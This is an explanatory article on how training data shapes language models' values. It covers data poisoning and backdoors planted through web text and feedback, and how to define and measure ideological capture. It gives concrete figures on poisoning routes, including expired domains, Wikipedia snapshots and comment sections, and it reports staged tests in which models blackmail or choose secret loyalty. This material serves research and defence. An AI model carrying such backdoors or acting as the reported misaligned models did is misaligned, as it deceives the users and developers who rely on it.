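# Protecting AI systems from malicious training data and ideological capture

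## How an AI model takes its values from data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the likely next fragment. It acquires its knowledge and manners through training rather than line-by-line programming. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model's predictions fit a large body of text, called the training corpus. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further on example conversations, ratings and tasks. A model gets its picture of the world and most of its habits of judgement from its training data, so anyone who can shape that data has some influence over what the model later tells people or does for them.

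Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may show all the time, or it may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue (the trigger) is present and that ordinary testing can easily miss. A newspaper archive can bias a model without anyone intending it, and a company that trains its own product to share its outlook is using its normal authority, so neither is poisoning. The material enters at the same stages in all these cases.

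### From web page to assistant

Most training text starts as web pages. Programs called crawlers follow links and save the pages they find in bulk, and many developers begin from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages collected this way. Extraction software then removes menus and other clutter. Filters discard pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or score badly on a quality test.

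These steps remove a lot of text, but they were not designed to catch manipulation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text a stranger could get through them by posting comments on other people's sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In a simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters. Multiplying these three figures gives about 0.13% of pages. That is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the open corpus whose filters the study used, and other experiments have planted a backdoor with as few as 250 documents. Online advertisements, by contrast, almost never get in, because the crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads. The estimate is based on one open pipeline, and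 large companies' crawlers and filters may behave differently.

Next, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the filtered corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue any kind of text but has no settled role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the base model as having learned to simulate many characters, one of which, the assistant, is drawn out and refined by later training. Developers often end pretraining with a stage called midtraining, which uses better or more specialised documents.

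Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by contractors, staff or other models. In preference training, people or AI systems compare two answers and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a scoring program or another model rewards the better attempts.

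The example answers seem to do the most to set a model's opinions. *Value Drifts*, a 2025 paper, tracked models' stances on contested topics such as abortion through post-training. It found that preference training on two popular public datasets barely changed the stances the models had learned from the example answers.

Ratings can still give a model an opinion when they favor one. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answer differently. They built training sets with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. When answering directly, models were more one-sided than their data on the questions the sets covered, whichever training method came last. On other questions, they leaned the same way but less strongly.

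Whether such a lean could be undone depended on the training method. In tests on one model, a second round of training on example answers, split roughly evenly between the parties, brought even extreme versions back to neutral. Training on evenly split preference pairs barely moved them, and some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore balance with any mixture of data. The leanings also passed to smaller models trained on the first model's outputs, even when those outputs contained no explicit opinion questions. Reinforcement learning can also spread good habits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw gains outside the training domains.

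The system prompt and retrieval also influence a model's answers, but only while someone is using it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company running the service places before the conversation. In retrieval, the model reads web pages or documents while answering. Neither changes the model's weights, so the effect ends when the instructions or documents are removed. How strong the effect is depends on the model's earlier training. When Liu and colleagues applied an override as the models answered, it flipped 58% of answers in models that had stayed neutral through both training stages, but 2% in models that had leaned Republican through both.

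### Who can reach which stage

| Who | Stages within reach | How lasting a change is |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who posts online | Web crawl, if the text survives extraction and filtering; retrieval | In the weights until the developer retrains, though post-training may weaken it; in retrieval, while the page stays up |
| A publisher or state | The same stages, but with whole sites and archives | As above, with a larger share of the text on a given subject |
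| A data contractor or rater | Example answers, ratings | In the weights; further example answers can reverse it |
| An employee | Filters, data mixture, post-training, rewards or system prompt, depending on the job | From minutes, for a system prompt that a colleague corrects, to the life of the model |
| The owner | Every stage | As long as the owner wants, since the owner can retrain |

Someone with little access to an AI system can make a more lasting change to it than someone with a lot. A stranger's comment is unlikely to enter the training data, but if it does, nobody can simply delete it from the trained model. An employee can rewrite a system prompt in a moment, but a colleague can restore it just as quickly.

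### Answers, beliefs and values

How much harm a change to a model does depends on whether it affects an answer, a belief or a value. Suppose someone wants a model to favour the aircraft maker Boeing over its rival Airbus. The smallest change would be to an answer. The model would name Boeing when asked which planes pilots prefer, but would still give an even-handed reply to a differently worded question about reliability. A changed belief would affect answers to many questions. The model would rate Boeing higher on safety, running costs and support, and would use those ratings when reasoning through a comparison. A changed value would guide the model's choices in new situations. If it were in charge of an airline's purchasing, it would steer the order to Boeing even when the bids favoured Airbus.

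That last condition separates a value from a belief. A model with a false belief about safety records may recommend the wrong aircraft, but good evidence in the prompt should be able to correct it. Evidence does not help if the model is working towards Boeing's success. ("Belief" and "value" here describe patterns in what a model outputs and does, and imply nothing about inner experience.)

Graf and colleagues tested something close to the middle case. They wrote short question-and-answer texts favouring one company in a pair (Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault, Pfizer over Moderna), mixed them into pretraining data, and tested the models on comparisons they had held back. After clean training, the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the promoted company 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. When the planted texts made up 0.01% of the corpus, it did so 71.2% of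 the time. The model had therefore done more than memorise the planted wording. However, the test only compared the probabilities of rival sentences and did not ask the models to make purchases or other decisions.

The clearest evidence about choices comes from an experiment with a fictional shipping business. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave a model 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit first cut that rate to 13%. In conversation, though, the altered model still described and endorsed the charter about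 as often as before, so interviews alone would not have revealed the change.

The same example answers can also teach a model different values depending on what it has read beforehand. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model on identical conversations expressing preferences among cheeses. One copy had first read documents that attributed those preferences to affordability, and the other had read documents that attributed them to attachment to America. The first copy then favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. A reviewer who had seen only the cheese conversations could not have predicted which value the model would learn from them.

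### Pretraining text and values

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining supplies only facts, with values coming from post-training. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They worried that a model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown would learn that AIs behave this way, and would then do the same when told it is an AI.

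Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. One model was trained on the ordinary mixture. For another, a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data removed most discussion of AI. Others were trained on the ordinary mixture plus invented articles, papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation chose either the aligned action, the one its developers and users would want, or the misaligned one. The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers generated the invented documents from the scenarios drawn from articles, and held back 1,503 drawn from a textbook to see whether any effect would carry over to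 scenarios not used to generate the documents.

All the models then had the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows the share of misaligned choices.

| AI-related text in pretraining | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web mixture | 45% | 40% | 41% |
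| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Misaligned examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 48% |
| Aligned examples added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 14% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to the textbook scenarios, for which no documents existed. The effect also persisted after post-training. The gap between the ordinary model and the one with aligned examples throughout was 36 points before post-training and 29 after. A line in the system prompt asking for a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant had a smaller effect, lowering the ordinary model's rate from 41% to 34%.

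The misaligned examples had less predictable effects. When they were spread throughout base training, they made no difference on the textbook scenarios, and after post-training that model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When the same kind of material was concentrated in roughly the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as many invented tokens, the model was worse than the ordinary one even after post-training. Timing may therefore matter more than volume, although the researchers could not afford to repeat their runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

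There are other reasons for caution. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting, and general personality tests on the same models showed little change. The post-training was also mild, with no reinforcement learning and safety examples that mostly covered toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on the same documents and then gave it reasoning training. The aligned and misaligned versions still differed in the expected direction on the two-option scenarios, but the difference was smaller. They mostly scored alike on realistic chat tests, and on tests of the model acting as an agent, neither differed significantly, on average, from a version trained without these documents. On one benchmark, the version trained on documents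 about misbehaving AIs did better.

Anthropic had better results with its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used different documents: discussions of the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, and stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on a large set of these cut a model's blackmail rate in a staged test from 65% to 19%, and the gains from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. They attribute the original blackmail to Claude's safety training having consisted almost entirely of chat, so that when the model had to act with tools, it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic situations. In a related test, misbehaviour rose when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

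If they are right, values from pretraining persist mainly where later training doesn't address them. That would fit how easily 164 contrary examples overturned the shipping model, and the two studies cited in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which found behaviours from pretraining harder to remove than those learned later. The planted company preferences fit less well, because ordinary chat and safety examples with no planted material removed more than 85% of the effect in the two largest models Graf and colleagues trained, and about 60% in the smallest. Those models are tiny by current standards, and it is unknown whether the same erosion would occur in a model the size of a commercial assistant.

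## What counts as ideological capture

People's choices shape every model's outlook, so influence alone doesn't make a model captured. The term "capture" comes from the study of government regulators, where scholars have long faced the similar problem of distinguishing an agency that works for an industry from one whose decisions the industry happens to like.

### From regulators to models

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. His examples included weight limits for trucks and licences for occupations. He later advised researchers to infer a policy's real purpose from who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reject that method in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find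 them whether or not capture occurred.

They define capture as the repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove it, a critic has to say what the public interest was, in terms that could turn out to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Much of the usual evidence doesn't meet this standard. For example, writers have often cited as proof a letter from 1892 that contains only a prediction. In it Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission that regulated railways, because he expected it to grow more inclined to take the railways' view.

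Calling an AI model captured also requires showing a cause, which is in one way easier than it is for a government agency. Nobody can rerun an agency's history without the lobbyists, but a developer can train a second model without the suspect documents and compare the two, much as Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI. Few outsiders could afford to do this. Capture in AI also comes in degrees, as it does in agencies. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would gain from scrapping or replacing it. Similarly, a model may still be worth consulting about trade if it slants its answers on one trade dispute, but not about elections if it misreports every one.

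The benchmark is harder to apply to AI models. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the statutes Congress has passed and the courts have upheld can stand in for the public interest. A company's chatbot has no such statute, and the company is usually free to give it a point of view. A model may also have been slanted from the start of training, so there may be no earlier, uncaptured version to compare it with. It has to be compared instead with the model the developer would have produced without the influence.

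Ideological capture happens when someone deliberately skews a model's values or picture of the world to serve a party or doctrine, at the expense of people who rely on the model and have had no fair chance to learn of the influence or refuse it.

Ordinary bias is broader than ideological capture because it covers any systematic lean, whether or not anyone is responsible for it. Open curation means selecting training data by criteria that outsiders can inspect, as when a medical publisher leaves out homeopathy and says so. Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. It uses the same example answers, ratings and rewards that a propagandist would use, so no one can tell alignment from propaganda by the technique alone. Censorship withholds information, but users can tell that something is missing when a chatbot openly declines to discuss a massacre. Censorship becomes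 a means of capture if the chatbot instead presents the government's version as settled history.

### The argument that capture is an empty charge

A sceptic can argue that this definition picks out nothing:

1. Every training corpus reflects somebody's choices.
2. Capture means departure from a neutral corpus.
3. No neutral corpus exists.
4. The charge of capture is therefore empty: it fits every model equally.

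In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six datasets used to train three families of open models, and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to about 6.3. In a test on news articles labelled by people, the classifier correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles and 59% of the left-leaning ones, so a failure to spot right-wing text probably does not explain the gap. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (0.88, where 1 is a perfect match).

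Different teams assembled the pretraining corpora, yet the stances expressed in them were very similar. This suggests that the similarity came more from the web data they all used than from any team's decision. People made choices that had a political result, but this looks like capture only if they made those choices for the sake of that result.

The claim that no neutral corpus exists has good support. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that nothing is fully politically neutral. A moderate view between left and right is still a political position. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself favours tolerance and civility. It is also impossible to confirm that an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intent.

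That point about intent also applies to the definition of capture above. But courts can infer intent from documents, payments and conduct, and training an AI system also produces documents that could serve as similar evidence.

Experiments suggest that even a single model has no fixed neutral point. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supportive, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. They then placed each model's neutral passages on a line between its own two one-sided versions. Only 12% of the variation followed a pattern, and the rest came mostly from how a request was worded. Of the patterned variation, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. The study used one translation of its prompts, so it cannot separate the effect of a language from the effect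 of the translation's wording.

Whether a model has been captured depends on how its outputs came about, not on how far they are from a political midpoint. Every judge has political opinions, but a court can still establish that a judge took a bribe, even if the bribed judge's rulings are closer to the average than an honest colleague's. A charge of capture can also be disproved, for example by records showing that nobody interfered with the model's training.

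A preference for open, contestable processes is itself a political value, and some governments reject it. Critics therefore have a reason to state their values when they accuse a model of ideological capture. Even though the accusation rests on disputed values, it still distinguishes one model from another.

### Four tests and their errors

Disclosure matters because users who don't know about an influence can't take it into account when they judge what the model says. But developers also hide their data mixtures from competitors, and they can't disclose a slant they haven't noticed. Fisher and colleagues also cite evidence that biased models can sway people's political decisions even when those people know about the bias. They propose a "political nutrition label" that lists a system's leanings and their likely sources, with separate versions for different countries and languages, but they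 leave open who should write it.

*Can those affected contest it?* This requires that outsiders can test the model, someone answers complaints, and users have rivals to switch to. Rivals are little help if they all lean the same way, and Fisher and colleagues describe most current models as liberal. Being open to challenge also lets organised groups put pressure on developers. When Anthropic published a measure of Claude's even-handedness in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported it in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a developer under pressure is correcting a real slant or adopting its critics' slant.

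The question *Whose interests does it serve?* is closest to the core of the idea, but it can lead to Stigler's mistake. An accurate account of a minister's corruption helps the opposition, even if the opposition played no part in producing it. A zealot may bias a model towards a doctrine in the sincere belief that everyone will benefit. It is more useful to ask whether anyone would have made the change if it had not helped the party or doctrine concerned.

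One test of ideological capture is whether the model still responds to evidence. A model that has picked up a false claim should drop it when a user supplies good evidence, while a model trained to defend a doctrine may explain the evidence away. The test is harder to apply to values, since a refusal to help with torture should not depend on the latest document in the prompt. A model that believes every document is also easy to manipulate. The test can miss capture too, because someone can remove evidence from the training data without making the model less responsive to it. It works best as a comparison, where the model gets equally strong evidence against each side's favourite factual claims, to see whether it demands stronger evidence before giving up one side's.

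No single test is enough to identify ideological capture. The strongest sign is probably secrecy combined with service to a particular party's interests, because innocent explanations for one rarely explain the other.

### Hard cases

| Case | Disclosed? | Contestable? | Whose interests? | Responds to evidence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An openly partisan chatbot | Yes | Yes, while users have alternatives | The party's, as announced | Perhaps poorly | Advocacy |
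| A company's published constitution | Yes, if training follows the text | Partly | The company's and, by its account, users' | Depends on the training | Alignment training |
| A slant no one intended | Not until someone measures it | Once people know of it | No one's by design | Usually | Bias |
| Two models with identical answers, one tampered with | Not the tampering | Not while it stays hidden | The tamperer's, in one model | Equally in both | Capture of one, if the tampering made a difference |

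A chatbot that a political party runs under its own name is like a party newspaper, because users know which party is behind it. The problem starts when users can no longer tell, for example when a news app offers the chatbot under another brand. This can also happen by accident, when a smaller model trained on the chatbot's outputs picks up its leaning, as in Liu and colleagues' tests.

A constitution here is a document stating the values that a company trains its model to hold. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes several such statements. In one, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and in another, it respects traditional values alongside progressive views. These are political choices that users did not vote on. Publishing them gives critics a text to check conduct against, much like the statute in Carpenter's proposal,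 although a company wrote it and no legislature approved it. The text cannot prove what the model learned, because the same example answers can teach different values. A constitution with an unpublished exception for the owner's interests would be a clear case of capture.

The slant that Ceron and colleagues measured is bias rather than capture, however much harm it does. It would be harder to classify if a developer discovered the slant, found it convenient and kept quiet. Carpenter and Moss require action, which might clear that developer. That seems too lenient when a company controls every stage of training, because leaving the data alone is then a decision. State media text that crawlers collect in bulk is also hard to classify, because the state meant to persuade its readers and may never have thought about models.

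The comparison between the two identical models depends on what "identical" means. If they only give the same answers on a test, they may still differ on other questions, and one may contain a backdoor or a secret loyalty. If they would respond alike to every possible input, users have equal reason to trust or distrust either model's answers. Their histories still differ, because someone has shown both the will and the access to change one of them. That matters for its next version and for deciding who is to blame. If that model would have turned out the same without the tampering, the attempt at capture had no effect on it.

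Some scholars would define capture differently. The law article *Regulatory Capture* separates capture from bribery and threats because those are acts of the regulated company. If capture describes only the condition of the captured party, either both models are captured or neither is. That definition is simpler for testers, but it would give an accidental slant and deliberate sabotage the same name.

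### Approximating and measuring neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue that developers should still try to approximate neutrality, which the philosopher Joseph Raz noted can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to do so. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the bias. Across a whole system, developers can have the model treat all users and topics alike, have it mirror each user's outlook, or document its leanings. Across the market, systems with different biases can offset one another. Each approach has drawbacks. Refusal can keep people from learning their rights, mirroring can entrench what users already think, and presenting all views can make weak claims seem more credible than they are.

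In tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was too balanced on questions about universal human rights. It gave a many-sided response 68.8% of the time, though the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate.

Developers mostly measure whether a model treats opposing requests alike. Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. A pair might ask a model to defend the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, two newer Claude models scored 96% and 95% in April 2026.

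Claude was grading its own work, which could have biased the results. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. The two models differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributes this gap to different standards for even-handedness, as GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

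OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores single answers to about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. A grading model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. The test excludes web search, so it does not measure the influence of retrieved pages.

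A model can help both sides equally and still frame them differently. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise two religions, it wrote a ten-point critique of Christianity but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam. A grading model compared each pair of answers for selective caveats, loaded wording and uneven demands for proof. The table shows these framing scores beside the same models' scores on Anthropic's prompts.

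| Model | Even-handedness, Anthropic's prompts | Consistency of framing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 98% | 61.5% |

A model that hedges every answer can score well on framing without being helpful, so Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately. A more serious problem is that their method, like Anthropic's, assumes that the paired topics deserve the same treatment. Where the evidence favours one side, symmetrical answers are misleading. Phan and colleagues accept that the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus, and suggest that developers might aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates on policy.

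The scores also depend on the language and the grader. Both companies built their tests mainly around American politics. When Amayuelas and colleagues applied Anthropic's approach in 16 languages, their chosen grader marked 14.5% of pairs as uneven. These failures were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change. The even-handed share ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three graders given the same pairs, though the worst topics and the direction of the lean were the same for all three.

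Another approach is to ask users whether a model seems slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall and two co-authors found users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that more of them trusted the answers after a small change to the prompt. However, trust is a poor guide to capture, because people also trust successful propaganda.

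Even a perfect score on these tests would not rule out capture, because they cover only familiar left-right disputes. A model made to favour one company or a foreign government could pass them. Raising a score also takes little training. Phan and colleagues needed only about 1,000 training prompts to lift the small open model Qwen3-14B from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's prompts, above every commercial model they tested. Someone hiding a different slant could train a model to score just as well.

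## How outsiders can poison training data and human feedback

A person with no access to a developer's systems can still influence a model by planting text online, but only if several steps succeed. A crawler must visit the page, and the extraction software and filters must keep the text. The model must then learn from it, and post-training must not undo what the model learned. In most early research on poisoning, researchers put altered material directly into a dataset, trained a model and measured the damage. This left open whether an outsider could have got the material into the dataset.

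### Altering web datasets cheaply

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an outsider could poison large image datasets. Publishers of these datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domains have since expired, so someone who bought them could serve different pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets, each with more than 400 million images. When they changed 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of one dataset, the model trained on it mislabeled a chosen picture 60% of the time.

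Text models face a similar problem with Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot can preserve vandalism that editors removed an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They did not account for edit limits and bans, which would probably stop anyone from making that many edits.

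Both weaknesses have remedies. Six of the image datasets now come with a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture, so download software can reject any picture that has changed. This also discards a lot of good data, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their fingerprints. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply its moderators' corrections before release. The researchers estimated that this would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes. A general web crawl is harder to protect because it has no moderators and no trusted original to compare against.

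### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training corpus. If an attack needs 0.1%, poisoning a corpus of a trillion tokens takes a billion tokens of planted text, and larger models become safer because they are trained on more data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks need a fixed share, using 72 models trained from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and the others, all of the two smallest sizes, on half or twice that, so the larger models had much larger corpora. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour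 because they could measure it during pretraining, and it is also fairly harmless.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the corpus for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

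The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. In one experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they fine-tuned an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones required.

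Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to the fine-tuning results. In these formulas, the number of poisoned examples needed grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. If the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker would need about three more poisoned examples for Llama and about five more for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The exact formulas are not very reliable, because the researchers found that small changes in the data or the method produced different ones.

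It is uncertain how far these results carry over to commercial models, which are much larger than 13 billion weights. A backdoor that makes an AI agent take harmful actions in a particular setting may also need more examples than one that produces gibberish. Anthropic, which took part in the study, points out that an attacker's main difficulties are getting any chosen text into a developer's training data and then making its effect last through post-training, rather than producing enough documents.

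### What survives post-training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a chatbot after post-training. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then post-trained them on example answers and preference pairs. They tried to plant four effects. Three depended on a trigger, after which the model would write gibberish, reveal the text of its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was to make the model favour one product over another or make a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas.

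Three of the four effects survived post-training. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, but post-training did not remove that effect, because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers. Gibberish was the most persistent effect and survived even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the corpus. The models were trained on only about 5% of the text in the full training run that the study imitated, so they were weaker than finished models of the same size.

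Souly and colleagues got a more reassuring result in a small test. They took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them on examples in which an assistant answers German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 it worked less than 30% of the time. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the backdoor almost disappeared. These examples directly countered the behaviour that the poison had taught. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't target it so precisely, although ordinary safety training would cover some of the behaviours attackers are most likely to choose, such as complying with dangerous requests.

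More recent evidence suggests the opposite for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that backdoors planted only in pretraining survived post-training on clean data in agents of up to 4 billion weights, and persisted more strongly in the larger agents.

### From a comment section to the corpus

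All these experiments began with the poison already in the corpus. To estimate a stranger's chance of getting it there through a comment, Graf and colleagues multiplied the three probabilities given earlier:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would therefore need to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible for someone who automates the work. Most attempts would fail immediately because 96.6% of pages have no comment section, and the attacker would post roughly 6,300 comments.

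On the other hand, the researchers counted every page with a comment section as open to strangers, though only about 23% of those they surveyed accepted posts without an account. If an attacker could use only that 23%, and those pages passed the later stages at the same rate, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so they couldn't measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would have stopped.

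The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment also differed from the comments in this simulation. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish, while the comments averaged 37.5 words of fluent English. Supplying as much text as the 250 documents would take thousands of these comments. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor, and a comment full of gibberish might not pass the filters as easily.

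The filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, and the same kinds of pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time. Most rejections therefore had more to do with the rest of the page than with the planted comments, which also limits what an attacker can gain by rewording them. When an AI model revised the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, the pass rate did not significantly improve.

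Rewriting does much more against some kinds of poison. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, gibberish survived in only 1.2% of them. In pages that paired a trigger with harmful answers, the harmful content survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%, which would break most backdoors of that type. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of pages. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text, including any opinion an attacker has planted in it.

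Website owners and developers can also act earlier in the process. Owners can require accounts and limit how fast people post. Developers can separate comments from a page's main text, which the filters in this study did not do, and then drop the comments or filter them more strictly.

### Why an opinion may be harder to plant than a trigger

A trigger can be a phrase that appears nowhere else on the web. Every document containing it then trains the model toward the same behavior, and no number of clean documents offsets this, because none of them contain the phrase. Documents that promote an opinion about a well-known subject, by contrast, are diluted by all the other training data on that subject.

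A larger corpus dilutes a planted opinion but not a response tied to a unique trigger. Suppose that a phrase is followed by the attacker's preferred continuation in k planted documents and by something else in m ordinary ones. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will give the planted continuation a probability of k/(k + m). For a unique trigger, m is zero, so the probability is 1 whatever the size of the corpus. The attacker needs only enough repetitions for the model to learn the pattern, which may be why the experiments found that a nearly fixed number of planted documents was enough. For an opinion, 250 planted documents against 10,000 ordinary ones give a probability of 2.4%. If the corpus grows tenfold and the number of planted documents stays the same, the probability falls to 0.25%.

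This is only a sketch, because real models generalise between phrases, and the results on planted company preferences from Graf and colleagues don't fit it neatly. Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per weight, so we can estimate how much planted text each model's training data contained. The table lists this estimate with the shift in preference, in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size.

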